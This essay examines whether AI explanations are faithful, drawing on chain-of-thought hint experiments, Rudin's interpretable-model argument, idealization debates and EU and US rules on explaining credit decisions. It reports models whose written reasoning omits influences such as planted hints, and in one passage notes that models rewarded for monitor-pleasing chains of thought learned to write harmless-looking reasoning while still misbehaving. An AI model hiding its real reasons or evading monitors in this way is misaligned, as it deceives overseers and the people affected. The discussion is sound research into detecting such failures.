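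They took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so those chains had contributed to them. They also sampled many responses to each question. Given a professor's hint, one small model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting. But an applicant receives only one explanation, and it may leave out the note even if another of the 16 would have mentioned it.

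Their third test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and x′ the question with the hint, and let c and c′ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the lender's model has a 20% probability of refusing our applicant when the file contains no note. If we leave the note out but insert the reasoning the model wrote when the note was there, the probability rises to 50%. The indirect effect is 30 points, so the note influenced the decision through the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. If we instead add the note but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 40%, the direct effect is 20 points.

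With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found clear indirect effects for all three small models in their main experiments, so the written reasoning helped produce the answers. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, which fits rationalisation better. Their automatic judge found only 31% of the mentions of the hint that people found, but the three-dots test gave similar results on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

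These results support the view that the chain of thought is part of the cause, but it is still not a good answer to our applicant. She would conclude from it that her finances alone had led to the refusal and would have no reason to challenge the note.

### What a mention does not prove

A model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it reached another way. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked models to explain answers that a hint had named. Explanations from one model, Qwen3-8B, mentioned the hint more often when the model had originally resisted it (16.7% of cases) than when the model had followed it (3.1%).

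Barez and colleagues add that even a high rate of acknowledgment does not show whether the other steps in the text had any effect or whether the text omits other causes. A developer could also train a model to mention planted hints without making it more likely to mention other influences.

### A standard of evidence for self-explanation

Someone who explains a decision afterwards may remember what led to it, or may infer a likely reason from the decision alone. Eftekharizadeh asks which of these a language model does. Answering this requires examining the computation that produces the explanation, because a model might use a hint when writing the explanation without mentioning it in the text.

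His experiments begin with a known cause, a hint before each question saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The hint raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then fixes that option as the answer in the prompt and asks the model why it chose it. In three of the four models he eventually tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the hint, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

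A model's activations may contain information about the hint while it writes its explanation. Researchers may be able to link that information to particular components, or change the output by altering those components. Eftekharizadeh argues that none of this shows that the explanation uses the hint. He therefore requires a control for each kind of evidence, one that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about which option the hint named.

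| Evidence | Another possible reason for it | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The chosen components did 1.85 times as well as the random ones, below the required 2 |
| Transport: activations from the answering run change the explaining run | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint | The two effects were almost equal, at 0.194 and 0.189 |
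| Recovery: a pattern in the activations reveals the hint, and editing it changes the explaining run | The edit would have an effect whatever the pattern meant | A pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels | In the strongest case, the scrambled pattern reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |

The transport test resembles an interchange intervention, with the answering run as the donor. The recovery test is the most targeted, and Eftekharizadeh fixed its rules before looking at the final data. He measures an edit's effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the hint. If θ is the effect of editing the real pattern and θ₀ that of the control, the share that has nothing to do with the hint's identity is

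R = |θ₀| / |θ|

The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R must be below 0.5. The real pattern must also have a clear effect, and the control's effect must be close to zero.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the pattern predicted the hint almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Erasing the pattern had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint. This was clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random pattern with similar statistics, and many researchers would have stopped at that comparison. But erasing the scrambled pattern had about 70% as much effect as erasing the real one, so the result failed. The real pattern had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B and a negligible effect in Qwen3-8B.

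A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the edit replaced the pattern instead of erasing it. The edit had only about 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint. It was also roughly three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other, which could explain its larger effect. Changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer under discussion, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the model responded to.

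Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests have "not established" that the explanations use the hint. The explanations might use it in a way the tests can't detect. He chose the layer where the hint was easiest to read, which tends to be an early one, and the explanation may use the hint at a different layer. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a planted sentence may behave differently from a bias learned in training. The controls are more useful than the conclusion about these four models, because they show that an R² as high as 0.95 can occur with almost no evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

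### Relying on reasons that may be incomplete

Many researchers already rely on models' written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% made claims that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. Developers have been more guarded. In its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

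Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote that admission and propose a different test. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave other language models a question and the answer of the model under study, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

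(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation delivers 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

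However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Prediction tests behavioural faithfulness, and the twin showed that one can predict a model's outputs from the wrong mechanism. Mayne's positive results and Eftekharizadeh's negative ones are therefore compatible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

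For some tasks, an incomplete account is enough. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient, although relying on it too much could hide errors in how the model works. Someone monitoring a model for bad behaviour needs only some sign of it in the chain of thought, and on hard tasks the model may have to write its plan down to succeed. Training can undermine this advantage. When researchers rewarded models for chains of thought that satisfied a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking ones while continuing to misbehave.

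Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's stated reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strict for a loan officer. The officer can check the applicant's income, debt and job history against the file and decide whether they justify a refusal, regardless of why the model refused. But like P in McDonnell's example, the applicant could act on the stated reason, and the model could still refuse her because of the manager's note.

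## Deciding how far an explanation may simplify

The lender's language model left the branch manager's note out of its explanation, so the applicant had no reason to challenge the note. But people can follow an explanation of a large model only if it leaves things out, and some methods, such as LIME, also describe the model inaccurately. An explanatory norm must specify how much omission and inaccuracy is acceptable.

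Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would let explanations simplify very little. She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use models that people can understand instead of explaining black-box models.

### Why a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model, built afterwards to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If the second model reproduced the first perfectly, a lender could discard the first and use the second. If the lender still needs both, the explanation must differ from the original model somewhere.

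An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%. Applicants who can't tell which group they are in can't rely on the explanation, and Cynthia Rudin concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

Even close agreement would not show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. Their model used race, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

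Her alternative is an interpretable model, which is restricted to a form such as a short list of rules or a score that can only rise with income. People can see how it reached a decision by reading the model's actual computation.

### How well the argument holds

The claim that explanations must be wrong is true of a second model meant to stand in for the first one everywhere, but many explanations are meant to do less. "With three more years in her job she would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan model, and the flat line that LIME can fit to our applicant's first two years in the job has no error. These explanations are incomplete rather than wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may contain too little to be useful. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks much the same as a heatmap of the evidence that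 it shows a flute.

A 10% error rate destroys trust only if people can't tell where the errors are. Suppose the lender explains the loan model with the rule "we approve applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 30,000 euros", and nine in ten applicants have been in their jobs for two years or less. The rule is right for all of them and can be wrong only for the rest. If the lender tells applicants this, each one knows whether to rely on the rule. The objection still holds if the lender doesn't tell them, or if the errors follow no pattern that people can recognise.

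The conclusion also needs a premise about accuracy, since a lender might accept an imperfect explanation in return for a much better model. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as income and debt. One piece of evidence is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. (If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.)

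Rudin's other evidence is closer to our loan model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on this data, and one of them, which she cites as her own work, won a prize.

She also offers a general reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and the larger and more varied this group of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, so the weaker of her two policy proposals fits the evidence better. It would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger would forbid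 the black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well.

Other researchers think the trade-off is real for some tasks. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers see a large advantage for neural networks at recognising images, translating and playing games. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that interpretable models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin answers with a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as a sparrow's throat. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks from which her colleagues built it. The premise that interpretable models can match opaque ones therefore has to be tested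 for each task. It seems sound for a lender with a table of incomes and debts, but none of this evidence concerns large language models.

*No silver bullet* argues that when people read an explanation off even an interpretable model by hand, it can contain any number of redundant features. For example, a decision tree might first split applicants into renters and homeowners, then lead to refusal for anyone in either group who owes more than they earn. A refused renter who followed her path through the tree would list renting among the reasons, though it made no difference. The paper proposes using a computer to find explanations that are correct and contain nothing superfluous, which can be done quickly for decision trees and rule lists.

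### Falsehoods that help

Fleisher restates the case against methods like LIME as an argument with three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the black box, it disagrees with the black box about some cases, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults.

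Take the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they never interacted, which is false. Physicists can add terms for the interactions and get more accurate results over a wider range, but they often prefer the simple law because it is close enough and they know when it fails.

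Biologists sometimes depart from the truth much further. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. One model explains this as a repeated game in which bats do best by helping those that help them. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which would otherwise make the benefit of sharing hard to see.

Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealizations, and Fleisher lists three things they do that LIME also does. They make a model simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, as the gas law does with interactions between molecules and LIME does when it greys out part of a photograph. They also set aside some real influences so that people can concentrate on others. Fleisher doesn't think these features are enough, since anyone can invent a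 simple, false model. An explanation must also fit the black box's behaviour and predict new cases. He concedes that successful uses of current methods may be rare, but argues that no principle rules them out.

That answers the claim that a false explanation can't help anyone understand a model. The comparison with physics is weaker when the reader is an applicant. Flagging works in physics because physicists know that molecules interact, so they recognise the zero as a simplification. An applicant who sees a 0 beside her years in the job doesn't have that kind of knowledge about the model and will probably take the 0 literally.

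Fleisher also defends the way LIME ignores large changes, arguing that people are more likely to make small ones. This is reasonable for income, but our applicant can add three years to her time in her job simply by staying.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the same methods for a narrower purpose, which is to help scientists understand the thing a model represents, as distinct from the model itself. Oh's principle of "bounded factivity" allows an explanation to be inaccurate if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests.

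In a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes, Klein and colleagues trained networks on stained sections of human pancreas and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied mainly on nerve tissue and on two kinds of cell other than the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually blame. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The team then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the cell clusters that produce insulin, and found it significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

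The measurements support the finding about fat cells whether or not the heatmaps correctly described the network. The study therefore shows that an explanation can suggest a good hypothesis, but not that it explained the model. Oh acknowledges that he relies on one case and hasn't worked out how to measure the bounds.

He also answers Rudin directly. An interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so he sees no reason to accept one simplification and reject the other. This is a fair reply for a scientist, but the difference matters to our applicant. An interpretable model that is wrong about borrowers may refuse her unjustly, but she can still see why it refused her, whereas an explanation that is wrong about the model gives her a false reason for the refusal.

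### Separating idealization from deception

So a norm needs a way to tell acceptable falsehoods from unacceptable ones. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) begins with an unacceptable one, from a Dutch government institute's 2021 model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the simplification had to be dropped.

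Her framework takes an explanation through four phases.

| Phase | Question | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for, and what must its recipient know about the model? | The purpose suits the setting |
| Idealization practice | What kind of simplification is this, and what justifies it? | The practice is well founded and serves the purpose |
| Ideals and rules | Which values govern the practice, and how can we test for them? | The explanation passes a test that reflects those values |
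| User-facing explanation | Do recipients understand its purpose and its limits? | They know how little it covers |

To try the framework out, Sullivan assumes that the methods aim at what the philosopher Michael Strevens calls minimalist idealization. This practice keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. The gas law meets the standard at low pressure, where interactions between molecules hardly affect the result. She considers three rules by which to test a method. Let b be the black box's output and e the explanation's:

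- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features of a case and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision unchanged.
- Prob: the probability that one of the other rules holds for x is greater than some threshold t.

Each rule has a drawback. Map doesn't test which features the explanation names, so an explanation with the wrong reasons can pass. Elimination has to be tested again for every decision. Prob may suit an engineer looking for faults, but a person affected by a decision usually wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

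LIME and SHAP fail the map test. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination. But Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that an adversary could hide the most important feature from both methods, so she infers that neither reliably passes the elimination test.

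The strength of this evidence varies. Map requires a local method to be right everywhere, which LIME isn't designed to be. A successful attack shows that a method can fail, but not how often. Such an attack is still a serious problem for an auditor who suspects the lender of hiding something.

Counterfactual methods fail mainly because developers confuse showing how the model decides with giving recourse. Only recourse has to account for side effects, such as those of selling the van. This requires a causal model, and Sullivan cites a survey which found that most recourse methods don't even aim for one. Developers also test recourse by asking whether people understand the model's decision boundary, when they should ask whether people can carry out the advice.

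Sullivan's verdict depends on the assumption that these methods attempt minimalist idealization, and one of her remedies is to drop it. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each is good for something the other does badly. An auditor could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. For example, Slack's attack on LIME didn't work on SHAP, although the attack on SHAP did affect LIME. Someone would first have to work out how to weigh conflicting explanations. Sullivan also cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) as evidence that several explanations can confuse and overload people, so she doubts that combining them would help outside engineering and auditing.

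A simpler remedy is to match the explanation to its purpose and tell the recipient what that purpose is. A lender that offers recourse can leave out the main reason for a refusal if it makes clear that it is giving advice rather than an explanation. Developers might also argue that explaining one decision at a time is a new kind of idealization with its own standards. Sullivan allows this but insists that they justify the new standards, since otherwise they could relabel any failure as a success.

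### One sentence from the bank

Suppose the bank writes to our applicant, "Your time in your job did not matter." This is true of small changes, because the local slope for her years in the job is 0, but a change of three years would have got her the loan, so the sentence is false for a change that large.

How far an explanation may simplify depends first on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a slightly wrong start date could have affected the refusal can use the sentence as it stands. The applicant wants to know why the model refused her and what to do now, so she also needs to know about larger changes.

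Read as a minimalist idealization, the sentence means that years in the job make no difference, so elimination is the natural test. To "remove" her one year, we have to replace it with another value, and the result depends on which value we choose. This is the same choice of baseline that caused trouble for attributions. If we replace it with 0 or 2, the model still refuses her and the sentence passes. If we replace it with 4, her score is 1 + 2 = 3, the model approves her and the sentence fails.

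Prob does no better. If the applicant's income and debt stay fixed and she has 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 years in the job, an explanation that ignores years always gives her a score of 1, which is right in three of the five cases. It always predicts a refusal, which is right in four. Sullivan suspects that even this 80% agreement is too low, and the explanation is wrong about the case the applicant most needs to hear about.

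The sentence also fails in the last phase, because she can't tell from it that it holds only for small changes. The bank could write, "Your first two years in a job do not add to your score. With the same income and debt, you would have got this loan after four years." This still leaves out the two hidden units and most of what the model does, but she can act on it without being misled, and it is only one sentence longer.

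### Understanding as an ability

Whether a simplification misleads depends partly on the reader, so a norm also needs a test of whether she has understood. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that researchers should stop trying to define explanation for machine learning and instead ask whether people understand the system. He treats understanding as an ability that people show by using the system successfully.

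He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who answers "because of the increase of CO2" when asked why the planet is warming knows the cause but may not know how it produces warming. Someone who understands can say what would happen if things were different and how to bring about a change. She may also be able to repair a system, profit from it or game it. An advantage of this view is that we can test for understanding by watching what people do, without guessing what is in their heads.

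Páez holds that an explanation needn't be strictly true. He prefers surrogate models of the whole system, such as short decision trees, and asks only that they be "true enough" for the task. He thinks less of local methods because a counterfactual shows people how to change an output but not why it changes, and an attribution shows which features were relevant but not why they were.

One of his examples supports Rudin more than surrogates. It is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which she helped develop, and it was about as accurate as some more complicated methods. The rules came from the medical data, not from another model. A hospital could use them in place of a black box, as she recommends.

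Success is an imperfect test of understanding because people can succeed for the wrong reasons, as the engineer could when predicting the twin's decisions. The natural solution is to give her more than one kind of task.

### What people can do with an explanation

Researchers can ask people to predict the model's output for a new case. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which Páez cites, heatmaps gave participants very limited help in predicting how an image-classifying network would respond to new images. Lim, Dey and Avrahami found in 2009 that decision rules led to better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations did.

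Another task is to spot a model's errors. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME's pictures showed that it relied on the snow in the background. A person who notices this can predict that the classifier will fail on a husky photographed in snow. But people may miss such faults if they see only favourable examples. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show heatmaps only for the correct label, which can lead people to trust even a model that is always wrong.

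For an applicant, the most important test is whether she chooses a better action. Suppose our applicant believes the bank's first sentence and stays in her job for two more years, which brings her score to 2. She then moves to another employer at the same salary, because the bank told her that time in the job didn't matter. Her score falls back to 1, though one more year in her old job would have got her the loan. She might have been satisfied with the letter, and she would have predicted the model's decision correctly for every application with up to three years in the job.

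People can act well with hardly any understanding. If a bank told a rejected applicant only "Apply again in three years with the same income and debt", she could follow the advice and succeed. But she would not learn from it that paying off some of her debt could shorten the wait.

Similar gaps appear in experiments, such as van der Waa's study of insulin advice, where two measures of understanding gave different results. Satisfaction is an even worse guide. Sullivan cites 2020 work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a model. Those explanations would have looked successful in a survey of whether people trusted the model.

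Researchers often don't run such tests. According to a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a study with users. A bank could test its own letters quite cheaply by giving each version to a group of people who have never seen the model, giving another group no explanation, and asking all of them what the model would decide in four years and whether the applicant should change jobs.

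## Finding out which explanation the law requires

A bank that has tested its letters on readers still has to check that they satisfy the law. Legislators and courts have set explanatory norms for automated decisions and for credit. None of these rules mentions Shapley values or circuits. Each specifies some parts of a norm and leaves others to the lender or a judge.

In the EU, the main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a decision solely by automated means and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does.

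### A telephone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how her score had been produced.

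The company told CK nothing more after losing, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided it had already done enough. CK sued again, and this time the judge appointed an expert, who said the company had to disclose at least her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For our applicant, that would be her income, debt and year in the job, the formula for the score, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the fact that anything from 0 to 2 years counts the same. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

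The judge had reason to want such a check. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down because it considered her too great a risk for €10 a month. The judge asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to reveal.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court began by comparing the language versions of Article 15. The term for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, and closer to "relevant" in Romanian. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both useful and intelligible. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles. The Court concluded that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result.

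The court also relied on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets a person express her view of an automated decision and contest it, and she can't do either properly unless she understands the reasons for the decision. The judgment so settles three of the four parts of an explanatory norm. The explanandum is how the company used this person's data to reach this result, the explanation must be true to what the company did, and it must enable its recipient to contest the decision.

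Sending CK the algorithm would not meet this standard. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Even an accurate and complete trace of a large network would therefore fail. The Court added that a company still has a duty to explain when its system is complicated.

The loan model is a borderline case because its formula is simple enough to fit on one line, but many applicants could not read it, and the GDPR requires plain language. The Court did not say how simple a formula must be before a company may just send it. The lender could almost certainly satisfy the law by writing instead, "You get one point for every 10,000 euros by which your income exceeds your debt, and one for every year in your job after the first two. You have 1 point and needed 3."

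"Your score was too low" would not be enough, because the applicant can't tell from it which of her data the lender used. The language model's letter would also fail, because it leaves out the branch manager's note and so doesn't describe what the lender actually did with her file. The judgment doesn't explain what a lender should do if it can't find out what its model relied on.

### One norm or two

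The Court then seemed to point to a different kind of explanation. It said that, for profiling like this, the Austrian judge could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which has to be accurate only about the model's outputs.

The phrase "actually applied" sounds more demanding. If an explanation must match the steps inside the model, counterfactuals can't be enough, because they are the same for the original loan model and its twin, which use different steps. If counterfactuals are enough, a lender needs to be right only about inputs and outputs. The judgment would then contain two norms, and a lender could choose the easier one.

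The wording of the judgment gives some reasons to doubt that. "Transparent and intelligible" describes the form of the information, and the Court had already said separately what the information must contain. The Court's formal answer repeats "actually applied" but leaves out the remark about varied data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is also more cautious, though it is not binding on the Court. It states that such information "could in particular be appropriate" for meeting the requirements of transparency and intelligibility.

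The company had described a calculation with equal weights and a good result, while the operator had acted on an assessment with a bad one. The Court held that if there really were two results, the company had to explain how it had reached the one that counted against CK. So a company may not explain a calculation other than the one it used, which seems to be what "actually" was meant to exclude. This doesn't mean CK was entitled to an account of the software's internal parts. The Court requires that she be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the press release adds "how they have been used". The Court also cites official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it.

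The judgment is therefore easier to read as setting one norm that requires modest detail. An explanation must describe the calculation accurately, but only in as much detail as the person needs to contest the result. At that level, "surplus plus years beyond two" is true of both the original and the twin, and a lender could convey much of it through counterfactuals.

This reading still limits which counterfactuals are sufficient. The Court spoke of varying the data "taken into account", which most naturally means all the data. If the lender says only that our applicant would have got the loan with 20,000 euros less debt, she won't learn that it also considered her years in the job. She would learn this if the lender listed all three changes that would each have been enough alone. She still couldn't tell that the first two years in a job count for nothing, which is the feature of the model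 she might most want to challenge. A national court would have to decide whether she needs to know that. The judgment also contains no rule for choosing among true counterfactuals, so it doesn't prevent cherry-picking.

It is less clear whether the law requires attributions. The Vienna court asked, among other things, whether CK must be told the influence of each input on her rating, and the Court neither required nor excluded this in its answer. The Shapley values from the comparison with Ruth might well help our applicant understand the refusal, provided the lender also gave her Ruth's figures.

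The right covers only solely automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer reads the score and then makes up her own mind. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that the score itself can be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

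### Trade secrets and who does the checking

The Vienna judge had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice said her right to check her own data comes from a different part of Article 15. It did not give her a separate right to check the explanation or adopt the expert's list of other people's scores. The Court therefore left the test, the remaining part of the norm, largely open.

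The Court's answer on trade secrets shows who could carry out a test. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body must weigh the interests on both sides, case by case and in proportion, to decide how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide the outcome in advance.

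Our applicant's lender therefore could not simply reply that its scoring method is secret. It would have to show the method to the authority, which might decide that the applicant should get the three changes but not the formula. With the formula, the authority could also run her application through it and compare the result with what the lender told her. CK had no way to do this. But the Court did not say how thorough such a check must be, or whether comparing outputs is enough.

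### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

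The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it is most useful when a person makes the final decision, a case the GDPR may not cover. The explanation must also cover more than the model. Suppose the lender writes, "Our model gave you 1 point out of the 3 we require, because your income barely exceeds your debt and you started your job a year ago. A loan officer reviewed your file and followed the score." This explains both the system's role and the decision. A list of Shapley values would not be enough, since the applicant couldn't tell from it whether anybody had looked at her file.

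Article 86 doesn't specify whether the main elements of a decision include what happened inside the model. If the officer simply followed the score, an explanation that stopped at "the score was low" would leave out nearly everything that mattered, so a court could reasonably require the reasons for the score. Those reasons would matter much less if the officer had refused the applicant because of a forged payslip.

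Annex IV lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must have ready for the authorities. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. The documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and its capabilities and limits. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it would owe one explanation to the authorities and another to the applicant.

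For the loan model, a provider could describe the general logic as the surplus plus the years beyond two. The provider would also have to explain why the designers gave no credit for the first two years. Our applicant might want to know this too, but the answer goes to the authorities, not to her. Letters to refused applicants would not meet Annex IV, because they would describe individual decisions, not the design.

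Annex IV doesn't specify how detailed the description of the general logic must be. The twin's provider could describe the surplus correctly without mentioning p and q. If it also claimed in the documentation that p alone holds the surplus, that statement would be false, and Annex IV prescribes no test that would expose it. Circuit findings vary so much with the analyst's settings that a provider has good reason not to volunteer them as established fact.

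The EU postponed these duties shortly before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for Annex III systems in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A lender's credit model therefore doesn't need Annex IV documentation until December 2027. A model already in use by then may not need it afterwards either, because Article 111 largely exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly.

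It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The postponement covers the obligations for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, which the 2024 Act set to apply from 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right, and the lender could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems stronger, since a right that depends on a classification is hard to use before the classification exists, but only a court can settle the point.

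### Principal reasons in United States credit law

Credit law in the United States requires a shorter explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account or worsening its terms. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation.

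The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A US lender has less to explain than the similar-sounding European phrase requires, because it must name the factors but may leave out how or why they counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her.

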